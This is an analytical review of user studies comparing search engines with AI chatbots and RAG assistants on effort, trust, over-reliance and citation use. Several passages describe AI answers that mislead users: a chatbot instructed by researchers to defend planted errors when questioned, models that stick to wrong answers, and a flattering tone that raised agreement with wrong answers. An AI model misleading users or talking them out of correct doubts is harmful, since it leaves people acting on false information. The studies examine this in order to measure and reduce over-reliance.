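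People's strategies also differ after the first request. Guan and Wang watched recordings of people researching unfamiliar topics. With Bing, people began with short queries, scanned several pages or read one closely, and then typed longer, more specific queries that might include the name of an institution. With Copilot, they started with a general question and narrowed it down in conversation. Some interrupted an answer as soon as they saw it was too vague, and asked again.

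One of Zubair and colleagues' participants found writing a longer prompt easier than searching with Google, where "you have to think about what's the best way to query ...". The study's timings don't show whether longer prompts take more effort, because they started when a person typed the first character and so left out any thinking beforehand. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports less favourable results for the AI assistant. In this experiment on finding live events, which appears to compare separate groups, people with a RAG assistant put more of their effort into writing requests and waiting for replies, and less into inspecting the results. The paper calls this "prompting fatigue" and links too little effort to poor outcomes. People using the chat also saw too little of the catalogue. They are less likely to come across a concert they would never have thought to ask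 for when a chat returns a few suggestions than when they browse a list.

### Bing against Bing Chat and Copilot

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, compared Bing with Bing Chat, a RAG assistant that Microsoft later renamed Copilot. One advantage of this comparison is that the same company supplies both systems. People completed three types of task with Bing Chat, and the researchers ran the same study with ordinary Bing. They logged clicks and reworded queries, and asked for ratings of satisfaction, credibility and success. They concluded that Bing Chat reduced effort and improved the search experience without any loss of credibility.

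*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises the results in more detail. Across 24 tasks, people using Bing Chat were more satisfied, clicked less and finished sooner than when they used Bing. They also felt more successful, although they performed no better. They may have overestimated their performance with Bing Chat, or underestimated it with Bing, where the work felt harder. To find out which, researchers would have to compare each person's sense of success with their score on the same task.

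Some of the saved effort came from reading fewer sources. Khodakov's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, found that people checked nothing beyond the answer in 53% of the Bing Chat searches. If the answers were good, those people saved time without doing worse. The equal average score is consistent with this, but skipping the sources may also have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

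It is also unclear whether the same people used both versions of Bing. Yazan and colleagues describe users who used both, but elsewhere in the paper they list the experiment among those that generally restrict participants to one tool. Khodakov refers to a separate search-engine group. Liang and colleagues write only that they conducted "the same study" on Bing for comparison. Until the design is clear, their results shouldn't count as within-subjects evidence.

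In Guan and Wang's study, posted in December 2025, every student used both Bing and Bing Copilot, but only five took part. One task was about urban green spaces and mental health, and the other was about robotics in schools. Participants took notes and then wrote four to six sentences for a class discussion. Those with odd participant numbers started with Copilot, and those with even numbers started with Bing. The researchers had participants turn off Copilot answers on Bing's results page to keep them out of the search condition.

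Participants looked at fewer documents with Copilot than with Bing, spent a smaller share of their time browsing, and rated their satisfaction, interest and enjoyment higher. One participant said that searching with Bing for even an overview or a single aspect of a topic left them tired. Participants felt that they had learned more with Copilot, though some said the opposite in interviews. Nobody scored the quality of the work, so the study doesn't show how well participants performed with either tool.

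Guan and Wang report significant differences in satisfaction, interest and enjoyment, but they used the Mann-Whitney U test, which is meant for two separate groups of people. A test suited to the design would compare each person's two ratings. With five participants, the standard paired test on ranks can't produce a significant result. If the tools were equally good, all five people would still favour the same one in 2 of 32 possible patterns, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers call their work a pilot, and its numbers are best treated as pilot results. The paper also lists Google Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, among recent developments, so the sessions may be well over a year older than the posting date suggests.

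The study's more useful finding is that people got frustrated at different stages with the two tools. With Bing, they got frustrated early, while trying to make sense of many pages at once. With Copilot, they got frustrated later, when they wanted specific examples and got general answers, and some went back to ordinary search. A single rating at the end of a session averages over both stages, so someone who struggled early could give the same score as someone who struggled late.

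The preference for assistants also held in a larger experiment. In *From Search to Dialogue*, 120 participants used both ChatGPT and Google for everyday learning tasks, and rated ChatGPT higher for user experience and satisfaction with learning. It is unclear whether ChatGPT was a plain chatbot or a RAG assistant. Khodakov randomly assigned each person to one tool, and also found higher satisfaction with an AI model, Grok 4.3, than with the search engine DuckDuckGo. In that experiment, the advantage disappeared among people who tend to search extensively before choosing, perhaps because they like comparing options and an assistant leaves them less to compare.

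Khodakov's experiment asked people to track down a former student and answer questions about their thesis, and to identify the condition of apples from photographs. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, but hardly anyone succeeded with either, so we can learn little about the tools from this result. Scores cluster near the bottom of the scale when tasks are that hard, and near the top when tasks are too easy. Equal performance is therefore informative only if people could have done noticeably better or worse.

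### Trust in health information

In *Trusting the Search* (2024), an early comparison of trust, Sun, Ma and colleagues had 21 people look up answers to health questions with both Google and ChatGPT. ChatGPT used the July 2023 version of GPT-4 without web browsing. Sixteen of the participants were women, and 15 were between 18 and 24 years old.

Each person answered three questions with one tool and three different ones with the other, and the researchers varied which tool came first. The questions, such as "What diseases are airborne?" and "How can I lower my heart rate?", came from a Yahoo forum and covered general facts, treatments and symptoms. Participants could keep searching or asking until they were satisfied. They rated their trust in the information after each question, and their trust in the tool after all three.

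| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Google | ChatGPT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 3.77 | 4.05 | 0.017 |
| Trust in the tool | 3.31 | 3.58 | 0.02 |
| Intention to use it for health questions | 3.57 | 3.52 | not reported |

People trusted both ChatGPT and the information it gave more, by a little over a quarter of a point on each measure, even though it retrieved nothing. The result for the information is more reliable because participants answered the eleven items about it very consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.95). Alpha was only 0.62 for the fifteen items about the tool, which suggests that those items did not all measure the same thing. The type of question made no significant difference.

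Higher trust did not come with a stronger intention to use ChatGPT. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, and the interviews suggest some reasons. People searched for health information mainly to get an overview or decide on a next step, and they followed advice selectively. One participant would drink water and stay in bed if the internet recommended it, but would not take a pill.

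When Sun and colleagues asked what made information trustworthy, participants talked about their own experience first. One had checked references that ChatGPT supplied, found them all wrong, and no longer fully trusted it. Others had lost some trust in Google because its results contained so much commercial material. Many trusted official health sites, such as the British National Health Service's, and compared several sources before believing any of them.

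They also judged information by how it looked and sounded. Professional vocabulary made it more credible, as long as they could understand it. One participant found ChatGPT's answers reliable because they explained the disease, then described the symptoms and ended by mentioning that there might be more. An answer full of "maybe" lowered trust, but so did one that sounded too certain. One participant felt that the truth in health matters is "never so straightforward". Garish colours or an unprofessional logo could put people off a web page, whatever its text said.

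These reasons help explain why ChatGPT scored higher, but they don't show that it deserved to, because a plain chatbot can get the structure, tone and vocabulary right and the facts wrong. The researchers measured trust but did not score the answers that people accepted, so the study doesn't show whether the extra trust was justified. The people Zubair and colleagues interviewed were warier. They didn't fully trust search engines either, but they valued being able to "go to the sources and then decide". The two results don't conflict, because the interview study had no trust scale, and a person can find a particular answer convincing while still having doubts about the tool in general.

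Sun and colleagues also report that trust in the information correlated significantly with trust in the tool for Google (0.61) but not for ChatGPT (0.28). With 21 people, two correlations can easily differ that much by chance, so the difference does not show that people judge an assistant's answers separately from the assistant.

### An AI summary above the links

Adding an AI summary to a results page is a smaller change than replacing the page with a chat, because the links stay where they were and people can ignore the summary. Schott, Silva and colleagues tested such summaries in an academic search engine for the social sciences (*AI Overviews in Academic Search*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote a paragraph about the top five results, based on their titles, abstracts and keywords, with a numbered link to each result. Users saw about half of the paragraph unless they expanded it.

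Thirty social scientists and social science students used the engine with and without the summary in September 2025. They had ten minutes per search to bookmark relevant publications or datasets. One search was on a topic they already knew and the other on a topic the researchers set, such as discrimination against EU immigrants. The researchers varied the order of the two interfaces and randomly assigned which topic went with which interface. Each participant therefore changed topic as well as interface. The effect of topic averages out across the group but adds noise to each person's difference between the interfaces.

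Average workload was 28.9 without the summary and 23.7 with it (p = 0.121). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 12 points to an increase of 1.5, so the summary could have reduced workload substantially or not at all. Ratings of usefulness, satisfaction and confidence were also slightly better with the summary, but not significantly. Mental demand, one of the six workload items, was about 10 points lower with the summary (p = 0.040). Schott and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the overall workload score did not differ significantly. They also did not correct for testing all six items.

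People behaved similarly with and without the summary. They opened an average of 3.8 results and bookmarked 5.0 with it, compared with 4.7 and 5.9 without it, and neither difference was significant. They expanded the summary about once per search. Half the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference, including one who hadn't noticed the summary.

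*Generative AI Summaries Do Not Increase User Engagement* (Rolon-Merette, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for Google's own summaries, called AI Overviews. Participants completed tasks on results pages with and without the summaries while the researchers recorded clicks, eye movements and cognitive load. The summaries drew more visual attention but made no significant difference to engagement or traffic to websites. Schott and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, add that people considered the summaries useful and that physiological measures showed no effect on cognitive load. Clicks vary a lot between people and tasks, though, so a modest drop that would worry a publisher can go undetected in a laboratory study.

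In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 36 people as they looked at copies of Google results pages, each with an AI Overview at the top. Participants engaged significantly more with the AI text than with the links below it, but they still scanned the links in much the same way as people in older studies. The top left of the page attracted the most attention, as it did before AI summaries, so some of the interest in the AI text may be due to its position rather than a preference for it over the links. Every page had a summary, so the experiment can't show how the same people would have behaved without one. The researchers had also removed the source links from the AI text, so participants could reach a web page only through the ordinary results.

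### What checking costs

The effort that a summary saves depends on how much reading it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone needs ten minutes to read five abstracts and one minute to read a summary of them. The total time with the summary is:

Total time = 1 minute + (share of the abstracts still read) × 10 minutes

A person who reads all five abstracts spends 11 minutes, a minute longer than without the summary. One who reads only two spends 5 minutes but relies on the summary for the other three. Nearly all the time saved comes from leaving sources unread. The formula leaves out the effort of deciding which two to read, which is part of the metacognitive load.

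One of Schott and colleagues' participants made the same point, saying they would not trust the overview "without checking it myself so it feels redundant". Another liked having a starting point but said that it "didn't decrease my job at all". Academic searchers are a demanding case because they want the documents themselves and will eventually have to read the good ones. The participants also had reason to check the overviews. Before the experiment, three of the study's researchers compared GPT-4o mini's summaries for ten queries with the material they were based on. They judged five correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. The faults included details that weren't in the source, guesses about how a result related to the query, and missing results. Ten queries are too few for a reliable error rate, and newer models may well do better, but a user who can't tell which summaries are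 faulty has to check the good ones too.

A summary can help even someone who checks everything, because it shows them where to begin. One participant used the summary to see whether their keywords were right, which is quick and doesn't require trusting the details. If mental demand really did fall somewhat, this could explain why it fell even though people opened nearly as many results.

AI assistants can save the least time when people look up simple facts. Participants in Zubair and colleagues' study took 54 seconds on average to find one with Google, hardly longer than it takes to write a prompt, wait and read the reply. They took ten seconds longer with Copilot. In the browsing tasks they were 23 seconds faster with Copilot, but opening and skimming one source to check the answer would take about that long and cancel the saving. Neither difference was significant.

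People seem to favour assistants for open-ended tasks, where an assistant can save them more reading. Zubair and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users were faster than Google users at browsing-type tasks and more likely to find the correct answer, though participants still preferred Google. But the results don't all fit a simple rule of using search for facts and chat for everything else. Zubair and colleagues also cite a series of travel studies by Luo and colleagues, in which people's preference for generative AI weakened when they had to make a decision. And according to Yazan and colleagues, participants in a study by Liang and colleagues were more satisfied with Bing Chat on every task.

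The effort of checking an answer also varies with the task. If Copilot names a Lisbon bookshop, one search can confirm it. If it writes a training plan for a first marathon, no single page will show whether the plan is sound, and a beginner would have to do much of the reading that the assistant was supposed to replace. Zubair and colleagues' participants said they turned to generative AI for subjects they knew very little about, where they are also least able to spot a mistake. One participant had found an easier way to combine the tools. When they didn't know what they were looking for, they described it to ChatGPT or Copilot, learned what it was called, and then searched for the name on Google.

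## Experiments that give people wrong answers

Most of the experiments described so far recorded how people felt about an assistant but did not score the answers they accepted from it. Other experiments measure over-reliance by giving people answers the researchers know are wrong, either because the model made a mistake or because the researchers planted one.

### Comparing cars with a search engine and a chatbot

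*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments from 2023. The tool it calls "LLM-based search" was a plain chatbot. In the first experiment, the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It had no memory of earlier questions, which made it more like a search engine and the comparison more controlled.

Participants imagined running a city delivery service and chose between two SUVs. The right choice was the one with more cargo space, measured with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Each person made five choices, using either the chatbot or a search engine that returned links from Bing. The first four pairs were drawn at random from eight popular SUVs. The fifth pair was the same for everyone, and the researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in it to bring out an error that GPT-3.5 often made by itself,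 which was to give the car's cargo space with the seats up.

| Measure | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, hard task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference was not significant on the easy tasks (p = 0.33) but was very large on the hard task. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost equally (p = 0.91), even though about half of the chatbot group had just chosen the wrong car because of the chatbot's answers.

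On the hard task, people who asked the chatbot more questions tended to do better. Of the 51 people with the chatbot, 30 asked a single question. The chatbot gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and most of these had pasted in the task's central question unchanged. The other seven, who tended to put the question in their own words, got a right answer. Ten people asked two questions, and six of them chose correctly. Eleven asked four or more, and all eleven chose correctly.

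These eleven people never saw the mistake, so their results don't show that they were more careful than the others. All their questions produced accurate replies, probably because many of them asked for one measurement of one car at a time. Splitting up the question helped because it changed what the model wrote, and it would not have helped if the model had learned a wrong figure for the car. All 27 people who received a wrong answer accepted it, and none of them reworded the question or looked up any figures afterwards. The over-reliance rate was therefore 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 100%. All 24 people who received a right answer also accepted it.

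The experiment made over-reliance likely in several ways. People could check an answer only by asking the same chatbot again, and they earned nothing extra for being right. The researchers put the hard task after four easy ones because over-reliance is more likely there. Dropout may also have affected the results. Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 people, but their published statistics fit an analysis of 80, with 51 using the chatbot and 29 using search. Random assignment seldom produces such an uneven split, so less patient people may have dropped out of the slower search condition. That could explain part of the 46-point gap, but hardly all of it.

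### How common hard tasks have to be

Whether the chatbot or the search engine gives better decisions overall depends on how many tasks resemble the 4Runner one. If p is the share of hard tasks, average accuracy in per cent is:

Chatbot = 95.3 × (1 − p) + 47 × p

Search engine = 92.3 × (1 − p) + 93 × p

If p is the share of tasks that are hard, the chatbot and the search engine are equally accurate on average when 3 × (1 − p) = 46 × p, which gives p = 3/49, or about 6%. The chatbot is more accurate on average when the share of hard tasks is below that, and the search engine is more accurate when it is above.

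This break-even figure is only an illustration, because it depends on the chatbot's three-point lead on easy tasks, which could be due to chance. If the true lead were one point, the break-even share would be about 2%, and if it were six points, nearly 12%. If there were no lead, any hard tasks would make search more accurate overall. Hard tasks also don't always produce wrong answers. The chatbot misled 27 of the 51 people who used it on the 4Runner, so a 6% share of hard tasks adds only about three wrong answers per hundred tasks.

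The calculation also leaves out time. If 10% of tasks are hard, people make the correct decision 90.5% of the time with the chatbot and 92.4% with the search engine. Over a hundred decisions, a person using the chatbot would make about two more mistakes but save roughly three hours, or an hour and a half per extra mistake. Many people would accept that when choosing a restaurant, but someone buying a fleet of delivery vans probably would not.

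### A false date that people pasted in

GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in an earlier experiment. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly assigned 95 people to use either a copy of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 without retrieval, or a copy of Google Search. Participants looked up the first woman in space and her age at the time, listed five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati, and checked three statements from a news article about the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen.

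People with ChatGPT said they needed 11 minutes for all three tasks, compared with 19 for people with Google. The average scores were almost the same (8.55 out of 10 with ChatGPT and 8.77 with Google), but the groups did better on different tasks. Everyone with ChatGPT got full marks on the space question, while the Google group averaged 8.19. Those who lost marks had often picked the wrong name from a page that mentioned several. In the fact-checking task, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.83 and the Google group 8.37.

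One of the statements was that the summit ran from 7 to 15 December, but it ended on the 18th. In the ChatGPT group, 71% marked the statement as true. When the researchers pasted it in and asked whether it was true, ChatGPT confirmed it, but when they asked for the summit's dates, ChatGPT gave the right ones. The car experiment produced the same pattern. Copying the task into the chatbot takes the least effort, and the copied wording was also the most likely to get a wrong answer.

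Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between ChatGPT and Google (5.38 and 5.30 out of 7), though people rated the quality of ChatGPT's information much higher (5.90 against 4.62). Yazan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of higher trust in ChatGPT, which the trust ratings don't support. Those ratings are also hard to interpret, because one statement on the trust scale was "I fully rely on the answers from the provided tool", and the instructions told participants to do that, without using their own knowledge or any other tool. Participants who doubted the date could only ask the same chatbot again, so the 71% partly reflects the rules of the experiment.

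People with more education did better at fact-checking with Google, but not with ChatGPT. This may be because skill at comparing sources helps little when there are no sources to compare.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when the chatbot marks low-confidence numbers. A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might write next. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5. Measurements appeared on a red background if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and on a green background if the probability was higher.

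All 120 participants used the chatbot for two easy car comparisons and one hard one. One group saw both colours, another saw only red, and a third saw plain text. On the hard task, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Accuracy on the easy tasks was high in all three groups.

The colours worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in one question on both the second (easy) and third (hard) tasks. All 19 were right on the easy task and wrong on the hard one, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either. In the two groups with colours, 5 of the 24 people who began this way followed up on the easy task, and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one. The extra checking therefore came mostly where people needed it, although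 about half of those who began the hard task this way still did not check.

Two features of the design favoured the colours. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one on the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get accurate figures, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake. They also chose a hard task on which the model was likely to give a wrong answer and assign it a low probability, so the red marks tended to appear in the right place. The experiment shows that people respond to well-placed warnings, but it doesn't show that a model's probabilities will place them correctly.

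A newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), used less accurate uncertainty marks. It gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links or use a Google search panel before deciding. One group saw uncertain words shaded in red, with darker shading for more uncertainty. This group agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no marks (73% against 67%), and the increase was about six points for both right and wrong answers. Accuracy did not improve (65% against 66%).

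A third group saw the answer as a diagram of arguments, each with its own uncertainty score. They searched the web on an estimated 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people whose answers had no marks, and also clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. Relying on the diagram would be useful if the scores were accurate, but the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident scores that current methods often produce for wrong answers. Readers may also take an unshaded word as confirmed, which would explain why shading increased agreement.

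Even fairly good marks produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and it marks 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it will mark an average of 4 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones, so about 70% of the marked answers are correct. People who check them will mostly find nothing wrong, and may stop checking.

An assistant can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 404 people looked up medical information using a search engine with a built-in language model. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in the system and their agreement with its answers, but raised their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers traced this gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained.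 Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. People could also look things up elsewhere, yet according to Yazan and colleagues, those who saw AI answers were still less accurate overall than a group without AI.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The large ones show how easily wording can change reliance. A phrase that makes people reject wrong answers will also make them reject right ones, unless the model uses it mainly with wrong answers.

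### When people are free to check

People in the car and climate experiments could use only their assigned tool, but Yazan and colleagues removed that restriction in their 2026 experiment. They gave 199 people a RAG assistant based on GPT-4.1 with web search, and a button that opened ordinary Google results. Participants could also use any other site or chatbot. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The assistant's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three, and the researchers varied which three it got wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages people opened.

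People who said they trusted chatbots more chose correctly more often when the assistant was right and less often when it was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 1.7 when the first answer was right, and by about 0.7 when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out across all the questions, so average accuracy alone would have shown no effect of trust.

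However, it is unclear whether trust affected people's choices or their choices affected trust, because the researchers measured trust after the questions. Someone who had caught three mistakes could well report less trust as a result. Someone who had wrongly rejected correct answers would also believe the chatbot had failed and rate it lower. These reactions would produce the same pattern even if trust had no influence on anyone's choices. Measuring trust before the first question would have separated the two explanations.

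Checking was mostly a habit. For every one of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 people never did and 54 did for only some questions. The correctness of the assistant's answer had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked selectively with other AI tools, but the records suggest that people check less selectively than they think.

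Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better accuracy either. This result probably depends on the questions, which the researchers wrote so that sources would conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but acknowledged that sources disagreed more on this question than on any other. A person who searched, found Estonia on several pages and agreed with the chatbot counted as over-reliant. Checking should help more when an official page gives a clear answer.

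People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. The difference may therefore be due more to the kind of person who asks a second chatbot than to the second chatbot's help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on checking AI answers against documents, gives a reason for caution. People shown an AI explanation of whether a claim was supported decided quickly, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Showing people the relevant passages saved time without lowering quality.

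Yazan and colleagues also varied the assistant's tone while keeping the facts the same. For half the participants, it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), but had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), so people may simply agree more with a friendly chatbot, whether or not it is right. The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers and describe it as subconscious, since only seven people mentioned warmth.

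People also seldom check an AI's answers when the original source is close at hand. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos, and some had an AI that gave plausible but false answers. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points for short videos and 33 for long ones. Depending on the condition, only 8% to 16% of people asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video. Participants' confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI helped or misled them.

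### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard records

People's behaviour might show when they are over-relying, even if their ratings don't. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people using a chatbot based on GPT-4. They call this a laboratory experiment, but participants took part online on their own computers. Participants ranked survival equipment for the moon and the desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

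The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong equipment ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about the Copenhagen trip, such as false admission prices. They told it to defend these errors if anyone questioned them. For the article and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of the planted errors that ended up in a person's final text. For the rankings, they compared the score each person got using the chatbot to the score they got without it.

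They then cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Five patterns stood out:

- On the trip task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute and left the text as it was. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- People with low over-reliance often began by scrolling slowly through the task itself.
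- When ranking equipment, people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its reply once and then worked alone.
- When summarising, people with high over-reliance scrolled quickly to an obvious place and copied or pasted a large block. Others placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words.
- Nine people with high over-reliance paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window.

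In the last pattern, participants paused, which looks like careful thinking. Some did doubt the ranking and questioned the chatbot about it, for instance by pointing out that there is no air on the moon. The chatbot defended its answer, and one participant wrote that "it convinced me". Noticing a mistake does not help much if people ask only the source of the mistake about it.

The copying patterns are weak evidence of over-reliance. If over-reliance is measured by the number of planted errors in the final text, people who paste more of the chatbot's text will usually score higher on it, whether or not they read carefully. The experiment also had no condition in which the chatbot was accurate. Pasting a good summary unchanged is efficient, and it would produce the same mouse movements. A program that warned everyone who copied a lot would therefore interrupt many people who had no reason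 to change anything. Liu and colleagues accept that time pressure and low motivation could produce the same behaviour, and say they have too little data to build a detector.

### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

One objection to these experiments is that people see far more wrong answers than they would at home. Yazan and colleagues' preparations support this. They had planned to use questions that search assistants had answered badly in an earlier public collection, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves.

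The objection is not decisive, because the experiments measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often assistants give them.

In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), researchers placed a deliberately wrong AI summary on a search page. They justified this as a way to see whether people would accept fluent but incorrect text. Researchers have to find an assistant's error rate separately, by scoring its answers to ordinary questions.

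Nor did all the errors come from the researchers, as this comparison shows.

| Experiment | System | Source of the errors | Checking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Plain chatbot, GPT-3.5 | Model's own, on a question chosen for it | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Plain chatbot, GPT-3.5 | Model's own | No |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Fixed answers, GPT-4o mini | Model's own, four of eight answers | Yes |
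| Yazan and colleagues | RAG assistant, GPT-4.1 | Model's own, lightly edited, three of six answers | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Chatbot, GPT-4 | Planted, and defended if challenged | Yes |

People readily accepted the models' own errors, so the problem is not limited to errors that researchers plant. Planting does matter in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because their chatbot could not back down from a wrong answer. They argue that models often stick to wrong answers in ordinary use too, but if a model corrected itself when someone objected, people would learn that their doubts were right instead of being talked out of them.

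A high error rate can make people warier, so these experiments may underestimate over-reliance in everyday use. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people agreed with wrong answers slightly less often as the session went on, but the change was not significant. They received no feedback, so many may not have noticed how often the assistant was wrong. In the car experiment, the error came after a run of good answers, which is closer to how people encounter errors in a tool that usually works.

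The error rate also determines whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones is the larger problem. Without uncertainty marks, people in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment accepted 52% of the wrong answers and 83% of the right ones. Half the answers were wrong, so in every 100 answers they accepted about 26 wrong ones and rejected about 9 right ones. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was wrong only 4% of the time, they would accept about 2 wrong answers in every 100 and reject about 17 right ones, so they would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything. In practice, they would probably learn that the assistant was usually right and reject fewer of its answers, including fewer of the wrong ones.

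## Experiments on whether people use the sources an assistant shows

A RAG assistant's citations are supposed to help people reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones. To use them this way, people have to open the cited page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. People who skip those steps may still take the links as a sign that the answer is sound. Experiments therefore have to measure how often people open the sources, and whether the links raise trust among people who don't.

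### How often people open a source

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several AI assistants in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with systems such as Qwen whose references were less accurate. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only about 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied.

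In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use Copilot, a RAG assistant, inside Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which can reveal a misquotation but not an error in the source itself.

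People who trust a system more seem to use its evidence less. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that trust correlated positively with following the AI's advice (0.43) and negatively with using the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". As with Yazan and colleagues' results, it is unclear whether trust affected checking or the reverse.

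Opening sources does seem to help. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, summarise a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources got better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that access to sources may help people spot errors, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

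An example with mostly invented numbers shows how these two effects can cancel out. Suppose 60% of people accept a certain wrong answer when it has no links. With links, 12% open a source, and only a quarter of them still accept the answer. If everyone else accepts it as often as before, the over-reliance rate is:

0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 60% = 55.8%

If the links make everyone else just five points more likely to accept the answer, the rate becomes:

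0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 65% = 60.2%

The benefit has disappeared, even though people who opened a source were much less likely to accept the wrong answer.

### Whether links raise trust by being there

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how links affected 4,927 adults in the United States in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine answers, which the researchers had collected from Google's AI search, a RAG assistant now called AI Overviews. The answers were to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines.

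The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. One group saw plain text and was told that AI had written it. A second saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet, the short extract that Google sometimes places above its links, and was told that AI had not written it. The paper calls this condition "traditional search", although participants had no list of links to compare. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with one addition: links, coloured highlighting, an explanation of AI search, or the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful.

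Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the trust score is the average of these ratings. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend. Both scales run from 1 to 7. The table compares four of the groups with the group that saw plain AI answers.

| Difference from a plain AI answer | Trust | p | Willingness to share | p |
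|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | 0.272 | +0.14 | 0.024 |
| Links added | +0.09 | 0.030 | +0.12 | 0.044 |
| Doubtful statements highlighted | −0.16 | under 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.002 |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.01 | 0.766 | +0.01 | 0.852 |

Li and Aral calculated these p-values by shuffling people among the groups 500 times and counting how often chance produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. These p-values are more conservative than those from the main analysis, which treats all 44,343 ratings as independent even though each person gave nine.

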